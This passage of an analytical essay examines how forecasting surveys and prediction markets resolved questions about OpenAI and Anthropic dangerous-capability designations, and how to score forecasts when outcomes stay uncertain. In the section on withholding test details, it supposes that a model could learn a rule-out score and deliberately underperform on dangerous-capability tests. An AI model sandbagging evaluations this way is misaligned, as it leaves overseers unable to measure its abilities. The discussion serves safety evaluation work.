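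A resolver would also have to choose between the single task and the whole sequence. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. In the trial, however, slightly fewer people with AI than without it completed the sequence. The per-task estimate favors AI and the completion rate slightly favors working without it, but both are too uncertain to contradict each other.

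OpenAI's definition of High compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The control group in a recent trial, novices working without AI models, may still have better resources than were available in 2021, in which case the trial would understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

The low completion rate in both groups supports OpenAI's 2024 argument that novices lack hands-on skills. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute how much protection this lack of skills gives. They argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people struggle to put into words. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

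The case and the trial can both be right because the case concerns a single determined attacker, while the trial estimates the average effect on its novice participants. A developer may be more worried about the few who would keep trying for months. In February, Anthropic gave similar reasons for remaining uncertain about Opus 4 and later models. It did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and it could test only safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

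The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. By the time Hong and colleagues published it, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and developers had no equivalent trial of that generation. The results are most useful for revisiting forecasts about models from around mid-2025.

### Reasons for withholding details

Hazardous content is the best reason for keeping test items private. A question about a difficult step in making a pathogen, together with a model answer, could teach an attacker something. Reed and colleagues still recommend publishing an example with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI did in an earlier study.

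The risk of helping attackers is rarely a reason to withhold the decision criteria. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a developer would rule in an ability if a model scored 80% on a virology task. A more detailed criterion could be dangerous if it named the step that stops most attempts, but the developer could leave out that step and publish the rest. Hazard was hardly an issue in the automated-research section of Anthropic's risk report. The section had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but it left out the full survey questionnaire, which METR needed to see how the questions were framed.

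Test contamination happens when a test's questions end up in a model's training data, so the model can memorise the answers. This justifies keeping most of a test private. Publishing a single example is much less risky, and publishing a rule-out score reveals no answers. A model that had learned the score might, in principle, deliberately stay below it. But keeping the score secret is weak protection, since such a model could do badly on anything that looked like a test of dangerous abilities.

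Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold elicitation methods, because the prompts and software that get the best results in a test can also improve a product. Internal data on the pace of research are also sensitive because competitors could use them to see how fast a company is moving. Competitors would gain little from learning the criterion itself, such as the line Anthropic drew at 0.6 on a private test, and Anthropic already publishes the doubling it uses as its threshold for AI research.

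A better defence for not publishing decision criteria is that developers may not have fixed ones. Anthropic, for example, weighed all its results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together. A developer that committed to a formula could be stuck with a bad decision if a test turned out to be flawed. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask developers only to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected. Developers could later revise the set if they explained why. A resolver could then at least check whether the results matched the developer's own description of a crossing.

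For details too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including its statement in the model report. METR's review shows how this can help, because METR found a miscounted answer that readers of the risk report could not have found. But Anthropic kept a general right to veto the review's publication, as well as to redact sensitive information. It used neither right, and METR wants later agreements to allow only redactions. Until they do, an outsider can't tell whether a critical review is missing because nobody wrote one or because a developer blocked it.

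Outside review also depends on someone requesting it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thought it should request one next time. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urged Anthropic to develop new tests for its higher weapons threshold with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for that threshold dated from May 2026.

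Reviewers can also miss problems in parts of a report they don't cover. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that the bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months in contractors' exchanges with its models. The filters are a safeguard, so their absence did not change what the models could do, but it matters for any forecast of the risk the models posed. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections of the February report, and a resolver could not have learned from the published test scores that the filters were off.

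## How forecasting platforms resolved precautionary designations

Forecasting questions have closing dates, so resolvers had to use whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had published to decide what had happened in 2025. Examples include four questions from a survey on AI progress and several play-money markets on whether an AI system had reached ASL-3.

### The AI 2025 survey

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people made forecasts for 2025 on AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) set out the questions and reviewed progress on them in May. According to Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $7,275 for creating the eleven questions, or about $660 each, which is too little to pay for much legal drafting.

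In four questions, respondents predicted whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, an AI system with a "pre-mitigation score" at or above a given level in its 2023 framework. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the results in January 2026 in a post written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Dean and Lifland work.

| Category | Level in the question | Median forecast | Organisers in May 2025 | Result in January 2026 |
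|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | yes | yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | yes | yes |
| CBRN | High | 30% | would be ambiguous | yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | would be ambiguous | void |

The first two questions were straightforward to resolve because OpenAI's ratings used the same terms. OpenAI rated deep research Medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium for autonomy, and both ratings came before it revised the framework in April 2025.

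The two write-ups disagree about OpenAI's starting ratings. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that o1-preview had scored Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI reported the reverse. Epoch AI is almost certainly right, because OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for CBRN in September 2024, and there would have been no reason to ask whether cybersecurity would reach Medium if it already had. The mistake appeared in a review written after the survey closed, so it probably didn't affect anyone's forecast. But someone who read only that review would think CBRN had to rise two levels for the question to resolve yes, when it had to rise only one.

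The respondents gave only a 30% chance to a High report on CBRN, even though three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

### How the CBRN question went from ambiguous to yes

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked that category differently. They also noted that OpenAI's newest models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High under the new framework. No OpenAI model had a High designation at that point, so there was no basis yet for resolving the question as yes.

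In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. Fortune (2025) described it as the first product OpenAI had "classified" as having a high capability for biorisk. That wording is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had found the model to have this capability.

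Epoch AI refers readers to the survey's website for the reasoning behind each resolution. Its own discussion of the CBRN result is about what a model could do. It quotes the 2023 definition of High, which a model can meet either by helping an expert develop a truly novel threat or by giving non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI thinks forecasters were right that models would struggle to do the first, but wrong to doubt that a model could do the second, because GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar".

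OpenAI's July 2025 statement doesn't support that reading, though it concerned an earlier model and so doesn't contradict a claim about GPT-5.2. But precautions tend to carry over from one model to the next, so a High label on GPT-5.2 would not by itself show that OpenAI had found the capability. Epoch AI also quotes the old threshold, under which a model's help had to enable "anyone with basic training". OpenAI had been assessing its models against the 2025 wording since April of that year.

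OpenAI had some evidence that its models were improving. On a test called World-Class Biology, ChatGPT agent answered four questions out of ten correctly, compared with 1.5 for o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. It also avoided a common error in a test of acquiring pathogens, although it did about as well as o3 on some other tests. These results make the precaution reasonable, but they are much weaker evidence than a demonstration that novices can build a weapon. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, published a few weeks after Epoch AI's post, could not establish even that those models helped novices.

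If the designation was enough to resolve the question as yes, ChatGPT agent had already met the condition in July, and there was no need to discuss GPT-5.2. If the question required the capability itself, the resolver needed evidence of it, which OpenAI said it lacked. Epoch AI's table adds to the confusion by paraphrasing the question as "Will the risk level increase from medium to high?" This paraphrase asks about the risk level itself and omits the requirement that OpenAI report the increase.

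Taking the original wording phrase by phrase shows how much the resolver had to decide:

| Phrase in the question | What happened in 2025 | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "reported by OpenAI" | OpenAI announced the designation publicly | Yes |
| "pre-mitigation score" | The new framework had capability levels instead | Roughly, since safeguards don't lower those levels |
| "High or higher" | OpenAI treated the model as High without definitive evidence | Depends on whether a precaution counts |
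| "on CBRN" | The new category covered biology and chemistry only | Depends on whether part of CBRN is enough |

There is a good case for resolving the question as yes, because it was about what OpenAI would report, OpenAI publicly applied the High level, and biology was the part of CBRN that most concerned people. Voiding was also defensible, since the organisers had announced it in advance and the scoring system in the question no longer existed. A strict resolver could have chosen no, because OpenAI never reported a CBRN score of High and said it lacked definitive evidence for the level it did apply.

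The change of mind could also have made the scoring one-sided. Suppose the organisers would have kept the question void if OpenAI had designated nothing, but were willing to resolve it yes once a designation came. The question could then never resolve no. Whatever they believed about the chance of a crossing, a forecaster who gave it 5% would get either a very poor Brier score of 0.90 or no score, and one who gave it 100% would get either a perfect score or no score. Nobody could exploit this, because the survey had closed four months before the announcement, but it would still have penalised everyone with a low forecast. The organisers may well have resolved the question no if OpenAI had designated nothing. We can't tell from their treatment of Persuasion, because OpenAI had removed that category altogether.

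Voiding the Persuasion question was more consistent, but the organisers could also have resolved it as no, since that was the literal answer to "Will OpenAI report a score of High?" The median forecast of 40% would then have scored 0.16. They evidently thought it unfair to reward people for predicting a no that OpenAI had made almost inevitable by dropping the category.

### What one resolution did to the scores

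The survey's median forecast of 30% on CBRN gets a Brier score of 0.49 if the question resolves yes, 0.09 if it resolves no, and no score if it is voided. Its logarithmic score is 1.20 for a yes and 0.36 for a no.

CBRN was one of only three OpenAI questions that counted, so its resolution largely determines how good the median forecasts look as a group:

| Resolution of the CBRN question | Average Brier score of the median forecasts on the OpenAI questions |
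|---|---|
| Yes | 0.26 |
| Void | 0.14 |
| No | 0.12 |

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. The median forecasts scored slightly worse than that under the published resolution of the CBRN question, but would have scored clearly better if it had been voided or resolved no. Epoch AI called the record on these questions mixed and named underestimating CBRN risks as one of the survey's main results. Voiding the question would have removed that result, and resolving it no would have meant that forecasters leaned the right way on all three questions.

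Two other groups forecast the same CBRN question on Metaculus, a platform where people submit probabilities and receive scores. In the summer of 2025, the public version, with nine forecasters, stood at 40%, and the version used by ten members of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team had closed at 65%.

| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Public Metaculus question, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
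| Harvard students, 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The group with the best score would have the worst if the answer changed. The scores are not a fair test of skill, because the groups forecast at different times, and a group forecasting in the spring of 2025 could have read OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning. But a newcomer deciding which group to trust on biological risk would reach opposite conclusions depending on which column they read.

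Resolutions also affect how forecasters judge their own records. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compared her forecasts from 13 December 2024 with the published resolutions and concluded that she "did fine" on the OpenAI questions. She came third in the survey overall. It was natural to use the published answers, but any score based on them depends partly on the resolver's view of what counts as a report.

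That resolver was Eli Lifland, who wrote in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he had committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of the resolution decisions and had chosen the scoring method. This was a sensible precaution, but it couldn't remove every conflict of interest, because colleagues of his were also competing, and one of them finished tenth out of 413. There is no sign that this influenced the CBRN decision. But with eleven questions, a ranking near the top can easily depend on one of them, and a resolver who knows the competitors is in an uncomfortable position when the wording allows three answers.

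### The same questions on Metaculus

The organisers also put their questions on Metaculus, where Romeo Dean moderated the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. The cybersecurity and model autonomy questions both resolved yes there, so the two platforms agreed on the two questions that OpenAI had answered in the old framework's terms.

The CBRN question needed more interpretation. The public version, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), opened in December 2024 and was due to resolve on 1 January 2026. Early in 2025, six forecasters put the chance of a yes at 27%.

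The forecast had risen to 40% by July and was still there in November, four months after OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High. It should have gone close to 100% if forecasters thought the designation counted, or fallen as the deadline approached if they thought it didn't. Only nine people had forecast on the question, so the figure probably stayed at 40% because hardly anyone was paying attention, though it could also reflect a real split over which reading the resolver would choose.

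Forecasters who did follow it had little reason to update their predictions, because the organisers had announced that the matching survey question would resolve as ambiguous. A forecaster who expects a question to be voided gains nothing by working out whether a precautionary designation counts as a report.

These questions typically attract few forecasters. The cybersecurity question had eight and the autonomy question had six. By comparison, 393 people forecast on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), a question that needed no interpretation. With so few participants, one person's change of mind can noticeably move the community forecast, and nobody may notice when the criteria stop making sense.

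Another Metaculus question asks for the dates on which OpenAI reports that an AI has reached the levels for self-improvement. The Manifold version, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, had attracted three traders. Its background text identifies the framework by version and date, April 2025, so a later revision is less likely to cause confusion about which definition applies. However, the resolution depends on the level "as reported by OpenAI", and on that phrase alone a resolver could accept or reject a statement like the one about ChatGPT agent. The answer options are also easy to misread. Traders gave 46% to "Before H1 2028" and 59% to "Before H2 2028", and some of them may have read "before" as "by the end of", which would change the date by six months and, here, the probability by 13 points.

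### The ASL-3 markets after Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's announcement of 22 May 2025 affected several markets. Each took its definition of ASL-3 from Anthropic's original policy, but their creators set different requirements for resolving them.

| Market | What it required | What the creator did about Opus 4 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a "dangerously ASL-3" model come out by the end of 2025? | The creator's best judgement that one had | Counted it | Yes, 23 May 2025 |
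| Will Anthropic announce that a system is ASL-3 by the end of 2025? | A public assertion "without hedging" | Planned a yes, then withheld it | Still open in October 2025, at 89% |
| When will there first be an ASL-3 system? | A credible disclosure, followed by a six-month wait | Counted it provisionally | "Other", 24 November 2025 |
| Will Anthropic's first ASL-3 system qualify for misuse, not autonomy? | A clear disclosure that Anthropic had found a model to qualify | Said "not yet" | Creator planned to count Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 |

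#### A yes within a day

Zvi Mowshowitz created the first market, which had 60 traders, and resolved it the day after the announcement. His 2024 version of the question, Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3*, had resolved no.

Judging by the replies on Manifold, Henri Thunberg asked for the market to resolve yes and Eric Neyman objected. Thunberg had bet 2,750 units of play money on yes and Neyman 50 on no, so each was arguing for the outcome he had bet on. Neyman quoted Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold. He took the market to be about whether a model had ASL-3 capabilities, not whether Anthropic had applied ASL-3 safety measures to it. Mowshowitz answered that a model is ASL-3 if the precautions have to be deployed, because "that's how actual danger works!"

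Mowshowitz had earlier told another trader, Mira, that he would wait for Anthropic to judge a model released at the end of the year "if the answer isn't obvious". Opus 4 came out in May, with more than seven months left in the year, and Anthropic had just explained that it had not reached a judgement. Waiting would have fit that reply better. But the written criteria let him make the final decision, and every trader could read them before betting.

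The market could also resolve yes if a model showed "low-level autonomous capabilities", though nobody mentioned this in the exchange. Mowshowitz had provisionally taken the phrase to mean that reasonable people would be tempted to give the model real tasks with real stakes because it made economic sense. Many people were already using AI models for programming for that reason in the spring of 2025, so the yes may have been correct on grounds unrelated to biological weapons. But Mowshowitz had also promised to use Anthropic's definition of autonomy if the company clarified it, and Anthropic's first policy had a stricter test.

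A trader on the second market thought that even this stricter test "isn't that hard". A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, so a model with a 7% success rate on a task had about an even chance of passing it.

#### The announcement "without hedging"

After the Opus 4 launch, the second market's creator, who uses the name cash, quoted Anthropic's statement that it had activated the ASL-3 standards and proposed to resolve the market yes the next morning. A trader called theincredibleholk replied that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that the model was ASL-3. The creator agreed that this looked like significant hedging and held the Manifold question open until Anthropic made a final determination.

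This is the clearest success in either case, though it nearly failed. The creator had written "without hedging" into the question but was about to count a hedged statement, and would have done so if a reader had not pointed out the problem overnight. The creator then followed the wording.

The Manifold price barely reflected the creator's decision that Opus 4 was not enough. It was 72% before the announcement, 93% two days after it, and still 89% in October, long after the creator had stated that decision. Traders may have expected Anthropic to finish its assessment before the end of the year, since "not yet determined" suggested that it would, or they may have expected the creator to give in. The question was due to resolve no on 1 January 2026 if no qualifying announcement came, and a forecaster at 89% would then have had a Brier score of 0.79. Anthropic is not known to have published an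 unhedged assertion in 2025 that a model met the weapons threshold, and in February 2026 it still wrote only that its models "potentially do meet" it.

#### One creator, two answers

A creator called Hedgehog ran both other Manifold markets and treated the same announcement differently in each. On the market about misuse and autonomy, a trader called Thomas42 asked whether the announcement resolved it, and Hedgehog replied, "a bit dicey, but I think not yet". On the market about the date of the first ASL-3 system, Hedgehog told traders that the announcement had started the six-month countdown and would count unless Anthropic later decided that the model was only ASL-2.

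The two decisions differed because the markets had different rules. The first market required Anthropic to have "found" that a model qualified, so it could not resolve until Anthropic said more. On the second, a provisional disclosure was enough to start a waiting period for corrections, and the disclosure would stand unless Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic neither confirmed nor withdrew anything about Opus 4 during that period, so the first market stayed open and the second resolved "yes".

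On 24 November, when the six months ended, the dated market resolved to "Other", which covered dates after the first quarter of 2025. The same day, Hedgehog proposed resolving the other market based on the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 and gave traders 24 hours to object. Hedgehog found the system cards "fairly confusing" on whether models had qualified, but thought Opus 4.5 qualified on CBRN "significantly more clearly than prior models". The evidence was Anthropic's statement in the model's system card that it had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate".

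That sentence is firmer than the one about Opus 4 because it lacks the phrase "not yet determined". But Anthropic determined only that the safeguards were appropriate, and under its policy they are appropriate whenever it can't rule out that a model has passed the CBRN threshold. The sentence was not a claim that Anthropic had passed that threshold, which is what Hedgehog had asked for.

Accepting the precautionary designation was understandable, since the market had been open for a long time, few people were trading on it, and a finding might never have come. But if the resolver had insisted on a finding, the market could have resolved the other way a year later. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, while it was still only treating its models "as though" they had crossed the lower weapons threshold. Read strictly, this made the AI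 research threshold the first that Anthropic claimed to have met. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic had rewritten the AI research threshold and its declaration named no model. Still, the resolution depended heavily on whether a statement about safeguards counted as a statement about the model.

#### Two more wordings

Manifold's *When will there first be a credible report that an AI system* depended on when the first public report appeared with "credible evidence" that a model was ASL-3. Two days after the Opus 4 launch, traders put the probability at 76% for the second quarter of 2025 and 11% for the first. The market could resolve without a finding or an announcement, so Anthropic's published test results alone could have been enough. But someone had to judge whether they were credible evidence of a crossing, and the results were mixed.

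Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* required a disclosure that Anthropic had found a model to qualify, but the answer was the date that model finished training. A "Never" option covered the case in which Anthropic closed or stopped building new systems. The question did not cover a company that keeps building them, gives them all the safeguards and never says whether they qualify.

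### Whether switching on safeguards amounts to a crossing

There is a serious argument behind Mowshowitz's one-sentence reply to Neyman. People care about thresholds because they want dangerous models handled as dangerous. If a developer can't show that a model is safe enough to release without extra safeguards, it is sensible to treat the model as over the threshold, and a forecasting question that doesn't count it is tracking a technicality. Resolvers who wait for an affirmative finding may never get one, because the developer has little reason to produce it once the safeguards are in place.

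The label's original definition gives the argument some support. Under Anthropic's first policy, the ASL-3 autonomy tests were what the company called "warning sign" evaluations. They used simpler tasks than the full ability it was worried about, so a model could trigger them without having that ability. ASL-3 therefore had some caution built in from the start, and someone who bet on the label in 2023 or 2024 could reasonably have expected a cautious developer to apply it early.

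Neyman's reading fits the text of the market better. The definition Mowshowitz copied into it was about systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse", which describes what a system does. A company's safeguards don't change that. Under Mowshowitz's rule, the same model could be ASL-3 at one company but not at another with better tests.

Mowshowitz's argument also depends on the words "have to", but Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model before it had the test results. He could have relied instead on Anthropic's separate admission that it could no longer rule out the risks, which is better evidence and would have supported a probability well above zero, though not certainty.

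Yes was a tolerable answer to a question that had "dangerously" in its title and a resolver who had promised to use his own judgement. But Mowshowitz's principle would be a poor general rule for scoring, because it would reward forecasters for studying how cautious each company is and ignoring the models. He had also reserved the right to resolve to a percentage in cases of uncertainty, but did not do so. It is hard to think of a better case for using that option than a model whose own developer had not decided whether it had crossed the threshold.

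Mowshowitz set a stricter standard in another market, Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*. He resolves it when he is at least 90% confident that a model from any company has met one of the exact definitions OpenAI had published by 19 December 2023. OpenAI's own designations don't determine the resolution, and the 2023 definitions apply until 2030 even if OpenAI revises them.

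In April 2026 the market was still open, and traders gave a 17% chance that the first threshold reached would be the one about an undergraduate with an introductory course creating a known CBRN threat. That option comes from a sentence in the 2023 framework that Epoch AI had quoted three months earlier, when it wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the bar. The market's resolver had not declared this or any other threshold met. The two may have applied different standards of proof, since "seems to have met" is compatible with a probability of 70%, which is well short of 90%.

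Freezing the definition also left it unclear. One trader, Harrison Nathan, pointed out that existing models could probably explain how to make sulfur mustard, a chemical weapon with a fairly simple synthesis. Mowshowitz said that this presumably wouldn't count and that he would follow the developer's intended meaning. Others asked whether a printed list of steps would be enough, or whether a person had to be able to obtain the materials and build the weapon. One wanted to see an expert make a novel weapon and then say that it would have been impossible without the model. OpenAI's text doesn't settle these questions, so a resolver who ignores OpenAI's later designations has to use their own judgment.

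### Which disputes came from the wording

If Anthropic had written in May 2025 that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, Neyman and theincredibleholk would have had no objection, cash could have resolved yes the next morning, and Hedgehog would not have needed Opus 4.5. The designation therefore caused the dispute over each of these markets. The disputes differed because each market's wording determined whether a model whose status was undecided called for resolving yes, resolving no or waiting.

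On the CBRN question, by contrast, a definite finding would have removed only one of two doubts. Even if OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT agent definitely met High for biology and chemistry, the resolver would still have had to decide whether that was a pre-mitigation score on CBRN. This doubt arose because OpenAI had revised its framework and the question had no rule for a revision. In May, before the precautionary designation, the organisers gave the revision as their reason for expecting an ambiguous result. The designation later added the second doubt, about whether a model that OpenAI treats as High is one that it reports as High. The persuasion question involved no designation, so it was voided entirely because of the revision and the question's wording.

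Better wording helped most with questions about what a company had said. "Without hedging" gave a clear reason not to count the Opus 4 announcement, and a similar phrase in the survey would have made the CBRN question easier to resolve as no. Wording made much less difference to questions about what a model could do. For example, one of Mowshowitz's two markets left almost everything to his judgement and the other fixed the definitions word for word, but both answers still depended on what he believed about models whose developers had not established their abilities.

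## Scoring methods for outcomes that stay uncertain

A forecasting platform has alternatives to resolving a precautionary designation as yes or no. It can drop the question, let the resolver state a probability, correct the score for the developer's errors, score a range of dates, or compare forecasters with other people. The earlier example of forecasters A and B, who gave 20% and 90% before a precautionary designation, shows how much this choice can affect scores.

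As before, q is the probability a forecaster states, and lower scores are better. S(q, 1) is her score if the model has the capability and S(q, 0) is her score if it doesn't. For the Brier score these are (1 − q)² and q².

### Voiding the question

Organisers who void some questions average the scores on the rest:

average = sum of (q − o)² over the resolved questions / number of resolved questions

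Voiding uncertain questions keeps the resolver's guesses out of the scores. It does little harm if the voided questions resemble the others, but more harm if crossings are more likely to be voided than non-crossings. Suppose four of ten models have crossed a threshold. Forecaster D gave each model a 40% chance of crossing, and forecaster E gave each 10%.

| Questions scored | D (40%) | E (10%) |
|---|---|---|
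| All ten: four yes, six no | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Half of each kind: two yes, three no | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| All but three of the crossings: one yes, six no | 0.19 | 0.12 |

D was better calibrated, but E scores better in the last row. That row shows the result if the developer made precautionary designations for three of the models that crossed the threshold and the organisers voided every question that ended in such a designation. The organisers could correct the averages by counting the remaining crossing four times, but only if they knew they had voided three crossings, in which case they wouldn't have needed to void them.

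As with voiding after a framework revision, a forecaster who knows the rule in advance should change her forecasts. Suppose the developer is the cautious one from the earlier Bayes example, which designates 95% of crossed models and half of uncrossed ones. If she believes there is a 20% chance of a crossing, there is a 1% chance that the model has crossed and the question is scored, and a 40% chance that it hasn't crossed and the question is scored. Her best forecast is therefore 0.01/0.41, or 2.4%. Readers who took that as her view of the model would be badly misled, because she believes the chance of a crossing is 20%.

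### Letting the resolver state a probability

In a fractional resolution, the resolver states a probability r that the answer is yes, and the forecaster gets the matching mixture of the two Brier scores:

score = r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

As in the earlier proof for the Brier score, the last term is the same for every forecaster, so the best forecast is q = r. A forecaster who doesn't know r should report her expected value of r, so her score depends on how well she predicts the resolver.

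That would be fine if the resolver's probability followed from the evidence alone. But a resolver has to start somewhere, and two people who agree completely about how the developer behaves can end up far apart. With the same cautious developer, a designation has these effects:

| Resolver's probability before the designation | After it (r) | A (20%) | B (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 0.23 | 0.55 |
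| 50% | 66% | 0.43 | 0.29 |

A wins when r is below 55%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and B wins when r is above it. The resolver's opinion before the announcement therefore determines who wins. In a small field, where forecasters and resolvers read each other's posts, a forecaster might score better by studying the resolver's past writing than by studying the model.

Fractional resolution is still better than a forced yes or no in one respect, because it keeps a resolver who is 60% sure from scoring people as though he were certain. But the averages need careful reading, because when the resolver's probability r is 50%, a forecast that matches it exactly still scores 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast on an ordinary question. Organisers can remove this effect by subtracting r(1 − r). This leaves the squared difference between the forecast and r, which makes clear that the score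 measures agreement with the resolver.

The logarithmic version, −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q), has the same best forecast. But if the resolver assigns a 1% probability that the model has crossed the threshold, a forecaster who stated 0% gets an infinite penalty, even though the model very probably hasn't crossed it.

### Correcting for the developer's errors

Meteorologists often have to score forecasts against faulty observations. Tornado spotters can be wrong, and so can pilots who report ice on their aircraft. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) showed that, when observations contain errors, ordinary proper scores favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth, so they can rank the worse forecaster of the truth first. If the quality of the observations changes over time, the scores can also hide a real change in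 skill.

Ferro corrects the score so that its average equals the score forecasters would have received against the true outcomes. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) builds the same kind of correction from methods for training machine-learning systems on mislabelled data.

For a capability threshold, the faulty observation is the developer's designation. Write e0 for the false-designation rate, the share of uncrossed models that the developer designates, and e1 for the missed-crossing rate, the share of crossed models that it doesn't. Let X be the corrected score after a designation and Y the corrected score when there is none. The averages should come out right for both kinds of model:

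crossed: (1 − e1)X + e1Y = S(q, 1)

uncrossed: e0X + (1 − e0)Y = S(q, 0)

Multiplying the first equation by (1 − e0) and the second by e1, then subtracting, eliminates Y. Eliminating X in the same way gives the other formula:

X = [(1 − e0)S(q, 1) − e1S(q, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

Y = [(1 − e1)S(q, 0) − e0S(q, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

The averages are right both for models that have crossed the threshold and for those that haven't, so the expected score equals the true score whatever share of models has crossed. A forecaster therefore does best by stating her real probability that the model has the capability. This assumes the error rates are the same for every model. If a developer raises false alarms mostly about its flagship models, a forecaster can improve her expected score by stating probabilities she doesn't believe.

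Take e0 = 0.5, e1 = 0.05 and a forecast of 30%. The ordinary Brier scores are 0.49 for a crossing and 0.09 otherwise, so

X = (0.5 × 0.49 − 0.05 × 0.09) / 0.45 = 0.53

Y = (0.95 × 0.09 − 0.5 × 0.49) / 0.45 = −0.35

Lower scores are better under this method, and a negative score is better than a perfect ordinary score of 0. The negative scores offset the worse scores a forecaster gets from false alarms. If the model hasn't crossed the threshold, she gets 0.53 the half of the time there is a false alarm and −0.35 the other half. The average is 0.09, which is the ordinary score she would get if the true outcome were known.

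The correction matters a great deal for A and B. Suppose that they give the same forecasts for many models, of which 20% have in fact crossed:

| Forecaster | Uncorrected average, counting each designation as yes | Corrected, after a designation | Corrected, after none | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (20%) | 0.39 | 0.71 | −0.63 | 0.16 |
| B (90%) | 0.34 | −0.08 | 1.70 | 0.65 |

Without the correction, B scores slightly better than A, which is the wrong ranking Ferro warned about, but A scores much better once the correction is applied. On any single designated model, however, B gets the better corrected score, even though that model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. An organiser who applied the formula to Claude Opus 4 alone would therefore have learned nothing about which forecaster was right.

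#### How many questions it takes

The correction makes scores noisier. Subtracting Y from X gives [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1), so the difference between the two possible scores grows as e0 and e1 increase. Here the divisor is 0.45, which makes the difference 2.2 times as large as it would be without the correction. Liu and Chen's formula for the variance has the square of this divisor in its denominator.

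In the example, the corrected score has about 7.5 times the variance of a score based on the model's true status, whatever the forecast. Organisers would learn about as much from twenty designations as from three models whose true status they knew. They would need about 39 independent questions for the average scores of A and B to differ by twice the standard error, compared with about five if they knew the truth. The forecasts of A and B are far apart, and organisers would need far more questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 20% from one who says 35%.

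Nobody has 39 independent threshold designations.

If e0 and e1 add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. This happens when a developer designates every model regardless of the test results, because then e0 is 1 and e1 is 0. In that case, Liu and Chen's mechanism gives everyone a score of zero.

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives another way to handle the noise, which is to add the errors to the forecast and leave the scoring rule unchanged. A 30% chance of a crossing implies a 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 63.5% chance of a designation, and an ordinary Brier score for that number is 0.13 if a designation comes and 0.40 if it doesn't. The forecaster still does best by being honest, and her scores stay between 0 and 1. But they no longer estimate her score against the truth, and according to the textbook, forecasts scored under different levels of noise may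 be ranked wrongly. That would be a problem when comparing forecasters who specialise in developers with different levels of caution.

*Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) proposed averaging the score over the possible true outcomes, given the observation. For a yes-or-no event, this is fractional resolution with r calculated by Bayes' rule. The paper proved that the variance of this averaged score is never higher than that of Ferro's corrected score. For A, the averaged score is 0.23 after a designation and 0.05 after none, a difference of 0.18, compared with 1.33 for the corrected score. Both methods average 0.16. However, the averaging method needs the share of models that have crossed the threshold as an input, and if that share is wrong, the average is wrong too.

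#### Where the error rates would come from

An outsider can count designations but not false ones. The observed rate is

share designated = (share crossed)(1 − e1) + (share uncrossed)e0

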